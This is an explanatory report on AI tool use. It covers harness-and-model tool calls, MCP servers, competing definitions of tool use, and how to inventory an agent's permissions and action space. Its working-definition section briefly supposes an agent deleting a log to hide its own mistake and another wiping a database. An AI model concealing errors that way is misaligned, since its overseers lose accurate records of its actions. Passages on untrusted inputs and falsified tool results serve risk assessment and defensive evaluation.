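# Tool Use by AI Systems: Defining It, Measuring It and Judging the Risks of Access

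## How an AI system calls a tool

Tool use is the ability of an AI system to operate things outside itself, such as search engines, code interpreters, browsers, accounts, machines or people, to reach a goal. Most of these systems are built around a language model, a trained network that reads and produces text. On its own, a model can explain how to book a train but cannot book one, and its knowledge ends with its training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two examples of these limits. A model without tools struggles to answer "Who is the president today?", which a single web search would settle, and it cannot attempt to sort the research papers in somebody's downloads folder.

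An AI system calls a tool using two pieces of software, a model and a harness. The model writes text, including requests for tools. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that reads those requests, carries them out and returns the results. Most of what matters in judging a system (what it can reach, what it can break and who can stop it) depends on how the work is divided between them.

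### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user types "move Thursday's meeting to Friday" into an assistant that has access to Google Calendar. Google offers tools for this, including `list_events`, which reads the calendar, and `update_event`, which changes an event. The entry for `list_events` in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes what the tool accepts and returns. (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to AI applications.)

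Before the model receives the user's sentence, the harness adds a description of each tool. Each description contains the tool's name, a line on what it does, and a schema, which is a formal list of the inputs and their types. Here is a shortened description of `update_event`. The full entry in Google's *MCP Tools Reference* has 23 inputs, and only the event's ID is required.

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
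  "description": "Updates an event on the given calendar.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "eventId":   {"type": "string", "description": "Find it with list_events."},
      "startTime": {"type": "string", "description": "New start, local time."}
    },
    "required": ["eventId"]
  }
}
```

The tool's description is part of the model's context, which is everything the model reads before it writes its next output. OpenAI's software puts these descriptions in the system message, the instructions that come before the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* warns developers that the descriptions take up space in the context and are billed as input. The model does not see the tool's code. The harness should also supply today's date, since *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists the current date among the facts that a model cannot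 get from its training. Suppose today is Saturday, December 5, 2026, so "Thursday" means the 10th.

The model's first output is a call to `list_events`, with a start and end time that cover Thursday and Friday. The model then stops writing. The harness reads the call, sends it to Google, and receives a list of events with their IDs, titles, times and attendees. It adds this list to the conversation as text and runs the model again on the whole record, which contains the user's sentence, the tool descriptions, the first call and its result. In the basic set-up of Anthropic's tutorial *Build a tool-using agent*, this record is the only thing that carries information from one step to the next.

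Suppose the list shows one meeting on Thursday, from 10:00 to 10:30, and nothing on Friday morning. (With two meetings on Thursday, a sensible output would be a question to the user.) The model now has the ID it needs, and writes a second call:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "arguments": {
    "eventId": "evt_4821",
    "startTime": "2026-12-11T10:00:00"
  }
}
```

The call contains no end time, because the tool keeps a meeting's length when only the start changes. It also contains no notification setting, so Google follows its default and emails every attendee about the change, even though the user never mentioned emails.

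The harness runs the call, adds the updated event to the record and runs the model a third time. This time the model outputs no call, only a statement that the meeting is now on Friday at 10:00, so the loop ends. That statement is also just text from the model, so one has to check the calendar to find out whether the meeting moved.

The harness returns errors to the model the same way it returns results. In an example from Anthropic's tutorial, a user wants a meeting with fifteen people, but the calendar accepts at most ten. The harness returns the error message, flagged as an error, and the model then offers to split the meeting in two or asks which ten people matter most. The model can also write several calls in one output, and the harness runs them all and returns the results together.

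### What decides whether anything happens

The model never accesses the calendar itself in this loop. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model writes a request, and software and permissions determine what happens to it.

The harness is the first place where a request can fail. If the model names a tool that the harness does not have, the only result is an error message. Developers can also use a setting in OpenAI's interface to prevent or force a tool call at a given step. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a person should always be able to deny a call, but this is a recommendation, and an application can leave that step out.

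The outside service can also refuse a call. Google accepts a `list_events` call under any of four permissions, two of which are read-only. It accepts an `update_event` call only under one of the two that also allow writing. If the user connected the calendar as read-only, Google will reject even a correctly written `update_event` call, and the meeting will stay on Thursday.

Where a tool runs also affects when the developer can inspect its calls. The developer's own application runs most tools, so the developer can inspect every call before executing it. Anthropic runs some others on its own machines, including web search and a code interpreter. One request may then set off several searches, and the developer usually receives the record only afterwards.

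### Function calling, code execution and control of a screen

"Tool use" is the broadest of several terms that people use loosely. Lambert reserves "function calling" for tool use in which the inputs must fit a declared schema, as in the calendar example. OpenAI and many developers treat "function calling" and "tool calling" as the same thing. Some providers can enforce the schema by preventing the model from producing text that would break it. This guarantees only the form of a call, so a call that has a valid ID but for the wrong meeting still passes.

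In code execution, the tool is an interpreter and the input is a program. Lambert gives the example of finding pi to 50 digits. A model may get some digits wrong if it recites them from memory, so it writes a short program instead, and the interpreter returns the exact answer. Such a program can also call other tools. To move forty meetings, a model could write one program that loops through them instead of making forty separate trips through the harness. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a version in which the program can reach outside systems only through tools that the developer has enabled.

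A system can also use a computer as a person does, with a screen, mouse and keyboard. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model writes a request to click at a certain point or type certain words, and the harness performs the action and returns a new screenshot. To move the meeting, the system would open the calendar in a browser and drag the entry to Friday. The loop is the same as before, but with a mouse and keyboard the system can operate whatever the logged-in user has open, while with `update_event` it can only change calendar events.

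### How models learn to write calls

The method that takes the fewest resources requires no training. The developer puts instructions, documentation or a few worked examples into the context, and the model continues the pattern. Wang and colleagues contrast this with training the model on examples of tool use. People can write these examples, larger models can generate them, or the model can produce its own, as in the 2023 system Toolformer.

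Lambert explains that training on examples teaches a model the format of a call and which tool to choose, and is often enough as a foundation. Training on preferences, where the model learns from comparisons between better and worse attempts, can improve its decision whether to call a tool or answer directly. Reinforcement learning suits longer tasks. The model works through a series of calls, a checker grades the outcome, and training makes the choices that led to good outcomes more likely. Developers typically exclude the tools' outputs from what the model learns to produce, so that it learns to write calls rather than predict what the tools will return.

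Anthropic trained its Claude models on thousands of successful runs with its own standard tools, such as those for shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), file editing and screen control. It reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same things. Anthropic gives no figures to support this, but the claim is plausible. If it is true, a model may do well in a test with one version of a tool and worse with another that differs only in its description.

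### Agents, ability and access

An agent is a model in a harness that takes several steps towards a goal, choosing tool calls as it goes. The calendar assistant is a small example, because the model itself chose to list and then update, and a fuller calendar would have led to different calls. A program that always fetches the weather and then has a model turn the numbers into a sentence is not an agent in this sense, because the programmer fixed the order in advance. Wang and colleagues start from an older textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent perceives its environment and acts on it. They conclude that a model whose only tool is a calculator is arguably not an agent under that definition.

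An agent's tool-use ability is easy to confuse with its tool access. Ability is how well the agent chooses, operates and combines tools to reach a goal, while access is the set of tools, permissions and credentials it has in a particular deployment.

The system with the read-only calendar has ability without access, because the model writes the right call but Google refuses it. A system has access without ability if it has full permission to edit the calendar but its model makes mistakes with times. Google's instructions for `update_event` are to give local time with no time-zone marker. If the model adds a "Z" to the end of "10:00:00", which marks it as universal time, the call would set the meeting for 5 a.m. for a user in New York in December. Google would accept the change because the system has permission, and would notify all the attendees by default.

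Different people usually control a system's ability to use tools and its access to them. The company that trains the model shapes its ability over months. Whoever deploys it sets its access, and can change that in a minute by approving one more permission. An evaluator therefore can't infer a deployed system's access from a high test score, or its ability from a list of its permissions.

### What an MCP server is

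In the example, the assistant reached the calendar through an MCP server. Google's *MCP Reference* defines such a server as a proxy that translates an outside service's responses into a form that an AI application can use. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents the protocol as a replacement for the custom connections that every new data source used to need. The operator of a service can now write one server, and any application that follows the protocol can connect to it.

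The application sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the names, descriptions and schemas of its tools, which the harness places in the model's context. When the model writes a call, the application forwards it as a `tools/call` request, and the server performs the operation and returns the result. A server may run at a web address, as Google's does, or on the user's own computer, as in the first version of MCP, which *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024) described at its launch. From the model's side, an MCP tool looks like any other. But its description comes from whoever operates the server, so connecting a server lets that operator write part of what the model reads.

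The July 28, 2026 version of the protocol also lets a server answer a call by requesting more input, such as a confirmation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The application then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, plans to use this before a query that would delete data.

Servers can also label their tools, such as read-only or destructive, and an application may use these labels to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Most applications treat the labels as untrusted hints, as they should, because labels can be wrong. For example, Google labels the calendar's `update_event` tool as non-destructive, which is meant for tools that only add things, but it overwrites a meeting's old time and can remove guests.

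### From research systems to working agents

Attempts to have neural networks run programs go back to about 2015, but the present form of tool use took shape in 2023. Toolformer could call a calculator, a question-answering system, two search engines, a translator and a calendar, and Gorilla, soon after, learned to use 1,645 programming interfaces. ReAct, from the same period, alternated written reasoning with actions, as most agents still do. OpenAI brought function calling to developers in June 2023, according to the chatbot vendor Kommunicate, and broadened the name to "tools" late that year. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, followed in 2025, and Lambert regards it as a step change in combining many tool calls with that reasoning. By the second half of 2026, agents were writing software in products such as Claude Code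 and Cursor and working inside office programs and company databases. They made nearly a fifth of the interactive queries that the software-monitoring company Honeycomb received in one month.

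## Deciding whether something is tool use

Biologists have argued over the definition of tool use since the 1960s, and researchers who define it for robots and language models have borrowed from them. The definitions still differ, so two people can inspect the same AI product and list different tools for it.

Four questions bring out most of the disagreement:

- Is the thing external to its user?
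- Does the user itself operate it?
- Does the user operate it for a goal?
- Does the user connect the operation with the goal, or does the operation just happen to help?

For the calendar assistant, the answer to all four questions is yes. The calendar belongs to an outside service, the model wrote the calls, the calls served the request to move a meeting, and the model listed the events first because the update needed an event ID. In harder cases, at least one answer is no or depends on where one draws a line.

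### Definitions from animal research

In 1970 the primatologist Jane Goodall, then known as Jane van Lawick-Goodall, defined tool use as an animal making something outside itself into a "functional extension" of its mouth, beak, hand or claw, and so reaching an immediate goal. Dani and Ramsey, in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, question the word "immediate", since chimpanzees that fish for termites sometimes gather their materials and then walk half a mile before using them. The definition also covers a rat that presses a lever for food, which biologists generally don't count as tool use.

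Two years later the zoologist John Alcock dropped the vague term "extension" and defined tool use by its effect. An animal uses a tool when it manipulates an inanimate object that its own body did not produce, and so becomes more efficient at changing the form or position of a separate object. This definition ruled out too much, including an animal scratching itself with a stick, which changes no separate object. In *Robot tool use*, Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) describe two more awkward cases. Captive apes threw faeces at human intruders, and a chimpanzee hit another with the dead body of a colobus monkey, which suggested that an ape might use a live animal in the same way.

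Benjamin Beck's 1980 definition covers all of these. The tool may be living or dead and may come from the user's own body. It may alter the form, position or condition of an object, another organism or the user itself. Beck was stricter about handling. The tool must be unattached, and the user must hold or carry it during or just before use and be responsible for orienting it properly. Biologists treated this as the standard definition for more than 25 years.

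St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, tested Beck's definition against a series of small scenarios. In one, a bird lowers a hook into a tube, catches the handle of a bucket and pulls up the food inside. Under Beck's definition, this is tool use if the hook is loose but not if it is on a string fixed to the tube, although the bird does much the same thing in both cases. In another, a chimpanzee puts on a hat that a researcher has lost. This arguably qualifies as tool use because the chimpanzee has altered its own condition, but it shouldn't count. The definition was also hard to apply to a real observation of a wild gorilla that tested the depth of water with a stick as it waded, because the stick altered nothing.

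St. Amant and Horton therefore defined tool use as control over a freely manipulable external object, with the goal of either altering a target's physical properties through a dynamic mechanical interaction or mediating the flow of information between the user and its surroundings or other organisms. "Freely manipulable" includes the hook on the fixed string, "dynamic" excludes the hat, and the information clause includes the gorilla's stick. That clause matters most for AI because a web search or a calculation, like the gorilla's use of the stick, doesn't alter a target's physical properties.

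Including a goal in the definition also separates behaviours that look alike. A wasp that pounds the ground with a pebble to flatten it is using a tool, but a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on the ground to open it, and flattens the ground by accident, is not. A vulture that drops a stone at an egg and misses is still using a tool. A drawback of the new definition is that it excludes a chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach fruit, because the boxes stay still once stacked.

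In 2011 Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck revised Beck's definition. They accepted attached objects that the user can manipulate, and added that the user must manipulate the tool directly. They also considered adding that an organism's "condition" may include its sensory input or knowledge, but decided this was unnecessary. Whether the gorilla's stick qualifies therefore depends on how broadly one reads "condition".

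Researchers still disagree about how to define tool use. In *Impacted Bones*, Hurwitz, Almeida‐Warren and colleagues (2026) list five definitions in frequent use and warn that conclusions about a primate's abilities may depend on which one a researcher adopts.

### Goals and understanding

Shumaker and colleagues' definition does not contain the word "goal". Brooks and Yamamoto (2021), in *Dog Stick Chewing*, agree with leaving it out because nobody can observe a goal directly. They would instead require a direct and immediate benefit to the animal. By that criterion, a teething puppy that holds a stick between its paws and chews it is probably using a tool, although they admit that nobody has yet measured whether the chewing relieves pain. St. Amant, a computer scientist, raised the same difficulty with goals on Oxford University Press's blog, where he asked whether wasps have "goals" at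 all.

The benefit test does not work well for AI. A calendar assistant gains nothing when it moves a meeting, so the evaluator has to look at its instructions and at what its successive actions were leading towards. This is easier than with wasps because the instructions are usually on record.

Whether the user must also understand the tool is harder to settle. Beck did not count the lever-pressing rat as a tool user, but accounts differ on why. St. Amant and Horton say it is because the rat does not carry the lever and the lever is fixed to the box. Qin and colleagues say it is because the rat does not understand the connection between the lever and the food. St. Amant and Horton's reading fits Beck's wording better, since the definition mentions holding and orienting the object but does not mention understanding.

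If the definition of tool use required understanding, we would have to look inside the user, or test it in many situations, before calling anything tool use. Biologists have found that tool use alone is weak evidence of understanding. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which Teschke and colleagues (2011) gave four problems to woodpecker finches that use tools, woodpecker finches that do not, and finches of a related species that never uses tools. The tool users did no better on the problems about physical objects, and excelled in only one general learning task.

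Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, respond by adopting a narrower concept called "tooling", in which the animal must deliberately grasp an object and, while holding it, use it to act mechanically on a target. Of the 201 kinds of tool use they identified in Shumaker and colleagues' catalogue, only 81 qualify. They also ask for repeated observation, because a single anecdote cannot show whether the use was accidental or goal-directed. Their example is a widely publicised report that puffins scratch themselves with sticks, which rested on one distant sighting and an 11-second video in which the stick touches the bird for less than a second.

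The demand for repetition applies equally to AI, because a vendor may offer one impressive transcript as evidence. The narrower concept does not apply, because software cannot physically grasp a tool. Dani and Ramsey's compromise is more useful, since it keeps the broad category but divides it by whether the user holds or releases the tool and whether the tool works mechanically or through information.

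### Definitions for robots and language models

Qin and colleagues' definition of tool use requires a robot to attach an external, lifeless object to its end-effector (the gripper or other device at the end of its arm) and to manipulate it purposefully for a goal. A broader definition they consider first, using objects in the environment to achieve a goal, fails because it would also count storing food in a refrigerator or standing on the floor as tool use.

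They started from Shumaker and colleagues' definition and made three changes. The tool must be inanimate, because the animate object a robot would most likely handle is another robot, and they leave that case to the study of multi-agent systems. The interaction may be static, so carrying things in a container counts. The goal may be anything, since humans use tools for more purposes than animals do.

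Adapting the animal definitions to software took a bigger change, because a language model doesn't hold anything. Even people don't always meet the requirement of direct manipulation. Dani and Ramsey note that Shumaker and colleagues class hunting with a spear or a bow as tool use but hunting with a rifle as "construction", partly because the shooter does not directly manipulate the bullet. A model that moves a meeting through a harness, a server and Google's software acts even less directly than the shooter. Wang and colleagues quote Shumaker and colleagues' definition as their inspiration, but end the quotation before the clause about holding the tool.

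*Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) gave the first widely used definition of a tool for language models. It defines a tool as an external module, typically called with "a rule or a special token", whose output enters the model's context. A tool may gather information, as a document retriever does, or affect the world, as a robotic arm does. Because a rule can make the call, a model has a tool under this definition even if a programmer's rule fetches documents for every question and the model never requests anything.

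Wang and colleagues define a tool as "a function interface to a computer program that runs externally to the LM", and require the model to generate the call and its inputs. They describe this as somewhat broader than Mialon and colleagues' definition. It is broader in that the output need not return to the context, but narrower in that the model must make the call, whereas Mialon and colleagues also allow a rule to do so. Wang and colleagues do not apply this requirement consistently, since they also remark that retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the context, can be seen as using a retriever tool. That fits their definition only if the model writes the query.

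Several later works depart from both. *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a small language model's tool use as interaction with external systems to perform tasks beyond the model's inherent capabilities. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) characterises tool use by an agent's understanding of what objects can be used for, as well as by function calling. *CORPGEN* (2026), which simulates office workers, drops the requirement that a tool be external. Its "cognitive tools", which make an agent set out plans, track tasks and reflect on the day's outcomes, act mainly on the agent's own reasoning.

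| Definition | External? | Operated by the user? | For a goal? | Connected with the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Lawick-Goodall (1970) | Yes | Yes, as an extension of the body | Yes, an immediate one | Not required |
| Alcock (1972) | Yes, inanimate and not made by the body | Yes, by manipulation | Not named, but must improve efficiency | Not required |
| Beck (1980) | Yes, unattached | Yes, held or carried | Not named, but serves to alter something | Responsibility for orienting the tool |
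| St. Amant and Horton | Yes, freely manipulable | Yes, by control | Yes, physical or informational | Control, without a test of understanding |
| Shumaker and colleagues (2011) | Yes, unattached or manipulable | Yes, held and directly manipulated | Not named, but serves to alter something | Responsibility for orienting the tool |
| Qin and colleagues | Yes, lifeless | Yes, attached to the end-effector | Yes, of any kind | Yes |
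| Mialon and colleagues | Yes, outside the model | Not necessarily, a rule may call it | Not stated | Not required |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, a program outside the model | Yes, the model generates the call | Not stated | Not required |
| *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes, by interaction | Yes, a task beyond the model's own abilities | Not required |
| *Defining AI Agents* | Not stated | Yes, by a call | Not stated | Yes |
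| *CORPGEN* (cognitive tools) | No | Yes, the agent decides when | Yes | Partly, since the choice depends on its goals |

Limiting tool use to tasks "beyond the model's inherent capabilities" would exclude important cases. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 14 models solved arithmetic problems with a code interpreter whose results the researchers had falsified. Without the interpreter, the models were right 85.3% of the time on average, so most of the problems were within their abilities. Yet on the problems that a model could solve alone, it adopted the false result in 33.5% of cases on average. An evaluator who did not count these calls as tool use would miss cases where a tool made the answer worse.

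### Outside the model or outside the product

For an animal, "external" is fairly clear, because the boundary is roughly the skin. Software has no such obvious boundary, and there are at least two places to draw one. It can go around the model, which makes everything except the trained network external, or around the product, which makes the harness and everything else the vendor supplies internal.

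An assistant that comes with web search, a code interpreter and a memory has three tools if the system is defined as the model alone, but none if it is defined as the whole product, until somebody connects it to an outside service such as a mailbox. An honest vendor using the second definition may therefore tell a buyer that the assistant uses no external tools, even if it typically runs twenty searches per answer.

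*Generative to Agentic AI* (2025) acknowledges that one could treat tools and external memory as part of an agent's environment, but counts them as integral components of the agentic system. It argues that using a tool is often a single call, without a long cycle of perceiving and acting, and that models often learn it from worked examples. It also assumes that an agent has at least a basic ability to use tools. The point about single calls fits a database lookup much better than a browser, since a browsing agent may need dozens of steps, each depending on the previous page. And how well a model uses something, or how it learned to, doesn't determine whether that thing is inside or outside the model.

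The line around the model is hard to draw because it moves as models improve. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) describes the boundary between a tool and an ability as fluid, since training can absorb some functions into a model while others must stay outside. A developer can train a model to do longer multiplications unaided, but training cannot give it tomorrow's stock prices or permission to send somebody's email. Wang and colleagues find a similar problem in programming, where a "tool" may be a function built into the language, a library that the program imports, or a function written for the task, depending on what one takes as the starting point.

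Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish a model, which generates outputs, from an agent, which adds the means of selecting and executing actions, and a deployed service, which adds infrastructure, permissions and organisational responsibilities. They argue that evaluators should often assess the complete deployed system, including its credentials and environment. An evaluator can assess the whole system for risk and still draw the boundary for tool use around the model, so that anything outside the model that the system can operate counts as a tool.

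Drawing the line around the model has practical advantages. The same search service counts as a tool whether the vendor bundles it or the customer connects it through an MCP server. Evaluators can also check for tool use, because each call has to pass through software that can log it. The drawback is that some simple things, such as a file of notes, also count as tools.

### Nine hard cases

The table below applies the four questions to disputed cases. The last column gives whether each case counts as tool use if we draw the system's boundary around the model.

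| Case | External? | Operated by the system itself? | For a goal? | Connected with the goal? | Tool use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator call | To the model, yes; to the product, often no | Yes | Yes | Usually, but needs testing | Yes |
| Search results inserted automatically | To the model, yes; to the product, it varies | By the harness, not the model | The developer's | Not by the model | No |
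| Private scratchpad | No | The model writes it | Yes | Often | No |
| Memory file | To the model, yes; to the product, usually no | Yes, if the model requests the reading or writing | Yes | Often | Yes, if the model requests it |
| Second model | To the first model, yes; to the product, often no | Yes, if the first model assigns the task | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Person reached by phone | Yes | The phone, yes; the person can refuse | Yes | Usually | Yes |
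| Fixed script that always calls the same service | To the model, yes; to the product, it varies | By the script, not the model | The programmer's | Only by the programmer | No |
| Robot's gripper | To a model that controls it, yes; to the robot, no | Yes | Yes | Needs testing | Yes for the model, no for the robot |
| Floor the robot stands on | Yes | No | It supports the robot | Not necessarily | No |

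Whether automatic search and the fixed script count as tool use depends on who makes the call. Both involve tools under Mialon and colleagues' definition, which allows a rule to call a tool, but neither does under Wang and colleagues'. *Empowering Real-World* (2025) includes such arrangements in its account of tool use but calls the early stage "passive and predefined", with the agent unaware that it is using a tool. The stricter definition is better for testing ability, because if the harness searches the web before every reply, good replies are no evidence that the model can tell when a search would help. The difference matters much less for judging risk, since a false or malicious web page enters the context whether the model or the harness runs the search.

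A developer can force a model to call a particular tool but let the model choose the inputs. This is still tool use, because the model writes the call. It shows that the model can fill in the inputs, but not that it would have chosen the tool.

Yang and colleagues tested whether it matters who operates the tool. They gave models the same false content as the result of a tool call, as information from the user, or as background text under a context heading. When the content was a summary supposedly written by a second model, the models repeated the false claims about equally often in all three conditions. With search results, the rates were similar for tool calls and user information, and higher for background text. With the code interpreter, the models accepted false numbers much more often when they had called the interpreter themselves. So a result from a test with inserted text may not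 hold for a model that makes its own calls, and the size and direction of the difference depend on the tool.

The scratchpad and the memory file both hold notes, but only the memory file extends the system's reach. What an agent writes in the file today can affect what it does next week, after the original conversation is gone. Mialon and colleagues discuss the scratchpad under reasoning, as a working memory for multi-step problems. Its text stays in the model's context, and nothing outside the model has to run. CORPGEN would call a structured version of the scratchpad a tool. That is a reasonable name for a programming device, but an evaluator who accepts it will list "planning" beside "email" as if both extended the system's reach.

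Yang and colleagues, Mialon and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all count a second model as a tool, and the definition from Wang and colleagues allows the external program to be a neural network. Qin and colleagues would treat the equivalent case in robotics as cooperation between agents. In the mathematical model in Krakauer's *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), agent and tool are the same kind of object, and the agent is whichever one sets the goal. By that criterion, a model that asks another to translate a paragraph is using a tool. If it hands over a vague request such as "sort out the accounts", and the second model decides what that means, the roles are less clear. But the first model still started the operation and can now reach, through the second, anything the second can reach, which is enough to count the request as tool use when listing what a system can do.

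The same reasoning applies to people. Wang and colleagues' definition covers the telephone program but not the person who answers. Some biologists use a broader definition, and Shumaker and colleagues count a macaque holding an infant as a shield against an attacker as tool use. An agent that phones a locksmith can get a door open without having any tool that opens doors. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki note that restricting a system's own access may leave other routes to harm if its outputs influence people. A person can refuse, so access through people is less certain than access with a password.

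Whether a robot's gripper counts as a tool depends on what the user is. Qin and colleagues treat the gripper as part of the robot's body and what it holds as the tool. Dani and Ramsey explain that biologists exclude body parts because tool use relates a user, a tool and a target, and a hand belongs to the user. But Mialon and colleagues give a robotic arm as an example of a tool, because their user is a language model and the arm is outside it. Both classifications are correct, so a report on a robot has to specify which user it means before counting tools.

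The floor is easier to classify. It is external and useful, but it is not a tool because the robot does not operate it. A calculator call is also easy to classify, except under the definition that requires the task to be beyond the model's own abilities.

### Which tool users are agents

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model with only a calculator is arguably not an agent. They base this on dividing tools into three kinds. Perception tools collect information from the environment, action tools change it, and computation tools only process information. A calculator is purely a computation tool, so it gives the model no way to perceive or act.

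The argument has two weaknesses. Russell and Norvig's textbook defines an agent as something that perceives *and* acts, but Wang and colleagues apply the definition to programs that perceive *or* act. A system that can only search the web is therefore an agent on their reading, but under the original wording it is an agent only if its answers count as actions. Many tools also fall into more than one category. Wang and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, in which one command may compute a square root, another may read a table and a third may add rows to it. The same system would therefore count as an agent when it runs some commands but not others.

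The argument is still right that only some tools let a system affect the world. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 MCP tools, draws a similar distinction and treats an agent's tools as defining its action space, which is everything it could do with the access it has. This distinction is clearer when kept separate from the word "agent", because a model that works through a long calculation, choosing its tool calls as it goes, is an agent with very little power to change anything.

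### The working definition

In the rest of this report, an AI system uses a tool when its model operates something outside the model, through its own output, to reach a goal. The tool may supply information, compute something or change something, and it may be a program, a machine, another model or a person.

Instructions and behaviour are the evidence for an agent's goals, which need not be the user's. An agent that deletes a log to hide a mistake is using a tool, even if nobody asked it to delete the log. The operation doesn't have to succeed either, just as a vulture that throws a stone at an egg is using a tool even if it misses.

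The definition does not require the system to understand how the operation relates to the goal. If it did, an agent that wiped a database because it misread a command would not count as having used a tool, and the definition would exclude some of the worst accidents. This understanding is instead part of tool-use ability, and systems can have more or less of it. Evaluators can test it by changing the task and checking whether the system adjusts its calls to suit.

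## Listing the tools and resources a system can reach

An inventory describes an AI system's action space in one deployment by listing its tools and the accounts, money, machines and people it can reach through them. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore, separates the action space from autonomy, which is how far the agent decides for itself how to pursue a goal. A coding agent that can browse the web and modify files has a large action space even if a person must approve each step, while one that can read every file but not change any has a fairly small one even if nobody supervises it. An evaluator should note approvals separately, because someone can quickly switch them off.

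The procedure has five steps:

1. List the tools that the harness declares to the model.
2. Sort them by function, and by permissions and environment.
3. List the resources behind the tools, such as credentials, money and people, with every route to each.
4. Work out what the general-purpose tools add, and what the tools can do in combination.
5. Check the result against the running system, and again whenever something changes.

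The first step, listing the tools, is easy because the harness already has to describe every tool to the model. For an MCP server, the evaluator can send the same `tools/list` request that the application sends. The 19,388 public servers in *How are AI agents used?* average about nine tools each, so a person who connects a server for one purpose will probably add other tools too. The evaluator has to add by hand any tools that the vendor runs on its own machines, such as web search.

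*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that manages agents, recommends recording each tool's version, inputs, side effects, permissions, rate limits and audit requirements, as well as the scope of each permission, meaning which resources it covers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which security agencies from five countries wrote together, describes a calendar bot whose scope is too broad because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A list of tool names would not distinguish that bot from a properly limited one.

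### Sorting tools by function

In August 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published two classifications of agents' tools. Both came from a January 2025 workshop with about 140 experts. The first, in NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, sorts tools by what they let a model do.

| Purpose | Type | Examples |
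|---|---|---|
| Perception | Sensors | Internal databases, internet search, monitoring, voice |
| Reasoning | Planning | Breaking a task into parts, path-finding models |
| Reasoning | Analysis | Scratchpads, calculators, simulations |
| Reasoning | Resource management | Memory, self-management |
| Action | Authentication | Logins, CAPTCHAs, wallets |
| Action | Computer use | Operating a website, an application or a whole computer |
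| Action | Running code | Code interpreters, file operations |
| Action | Software extensions | Calendars, social media interfaces |
| Action | Physical extensions | Robotic arms, laboratory tools, robots in open settings |
| Action | Human interaction | Phone calls |
| Action | Agent interaction | Sub-agents, other organisations' agents |

The table is a good checklist for evaluators because it includes logins and phone calls, which a vendor may not think of as tools. However, a single tool can fit several types, as Wang and colleagues showed with SQL. The simplest remedy is to list operations instead of products, with separate lines for reading email and sending email. If an operation still fits two types, the evaluator can file it under the one with the greater effect on the world.

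Some of the labels understate what a tool can do. Memory is classed as reasoning, although a memory file can affect an agent's later actions. Software extensions range from tools that move a meeting to tools that trade on a financial market. When Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute used NIST's categories in *How are AI agents used?*, the instructions for sorting the tools gave `execute_trade` as an example of a software extension.

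### Sorting by permissions and environment

The second classification from NIST combines what a tool may do with where it does it. The cells contain NIST's examples of agent systems.

| Environment | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Retrieval-augmented generation | Use of a particular application or its programming interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
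| Untrusted | Deep research | Browser use | Computer use |

"Write" means the tool can change something, and "constrained" means the developer has limited the changes, as with `update_event`. In deep research, an agent reads many web pages and writes a report on them.

NIST contrasts the open internet with "sanitized settings" but does not define "trusted" exactly. A practical test is to ask who can add content to a resource. Any stranger can add text to an inbox by sending a message, and often to a calendar by sending an invitation, so an agent that reads either one is working with untrusted content, even if the company runs the software itself.

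It also matters where an action takes effect. IMDA distinguishes tools confined to a sandbox (a closed environment from which they cannot affect other systems), tools that reach the organisation's internal systems, and tools that reach external ones. Email shows why both questions are necessary. Reading a message brings in outside text, sending one has an effect outside, and an agent may have permission to do only one of these.

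Read-only tools belong in the inventory too, because an agent that has read the payroll, for example, can repeat it in any message it sends. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts any request that makes an outside system read, compute or transmit information as a tool invocation, and requires authorisation for low-risk reads as well as writes.

### Seven ways to classify tools

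Workshop participants proposed seven approaches, including the two used in the tables above, functionality and access patterns. NIST lists the approaches and notes that several depend on how people deploy a tool. The last column of the table below adds the main thing each approach misses.

| Approach | What it asks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | What does the tool make possible? | The stakes, since a market trade and a calendar edit can have the same label |
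| Access patterns | Can it reach external resources, and can it write? | The value of what it reaches, since a test file and a payroll file look alike |
| Risk | How severe, lasting and reversible are the possible harms? | Any answer for the tool alone, since harm depends on the deployment |
| Reliability | Does the model use it consistently, and does the tool itself work? | Reach, since a tool that never fails may still open everything |
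| Modality | Does it work through text, images or robot commands? | Consequences, since a weather report and a bank transfer can both be text |
| Monitoring | Can existing logs or transcripts capture its effects? | Prevention, since a log may record an irreversible act too late |
| Autonomy | How far can the agent use it without the user? | The tool itself, since the answer comes from the harness and its settings |

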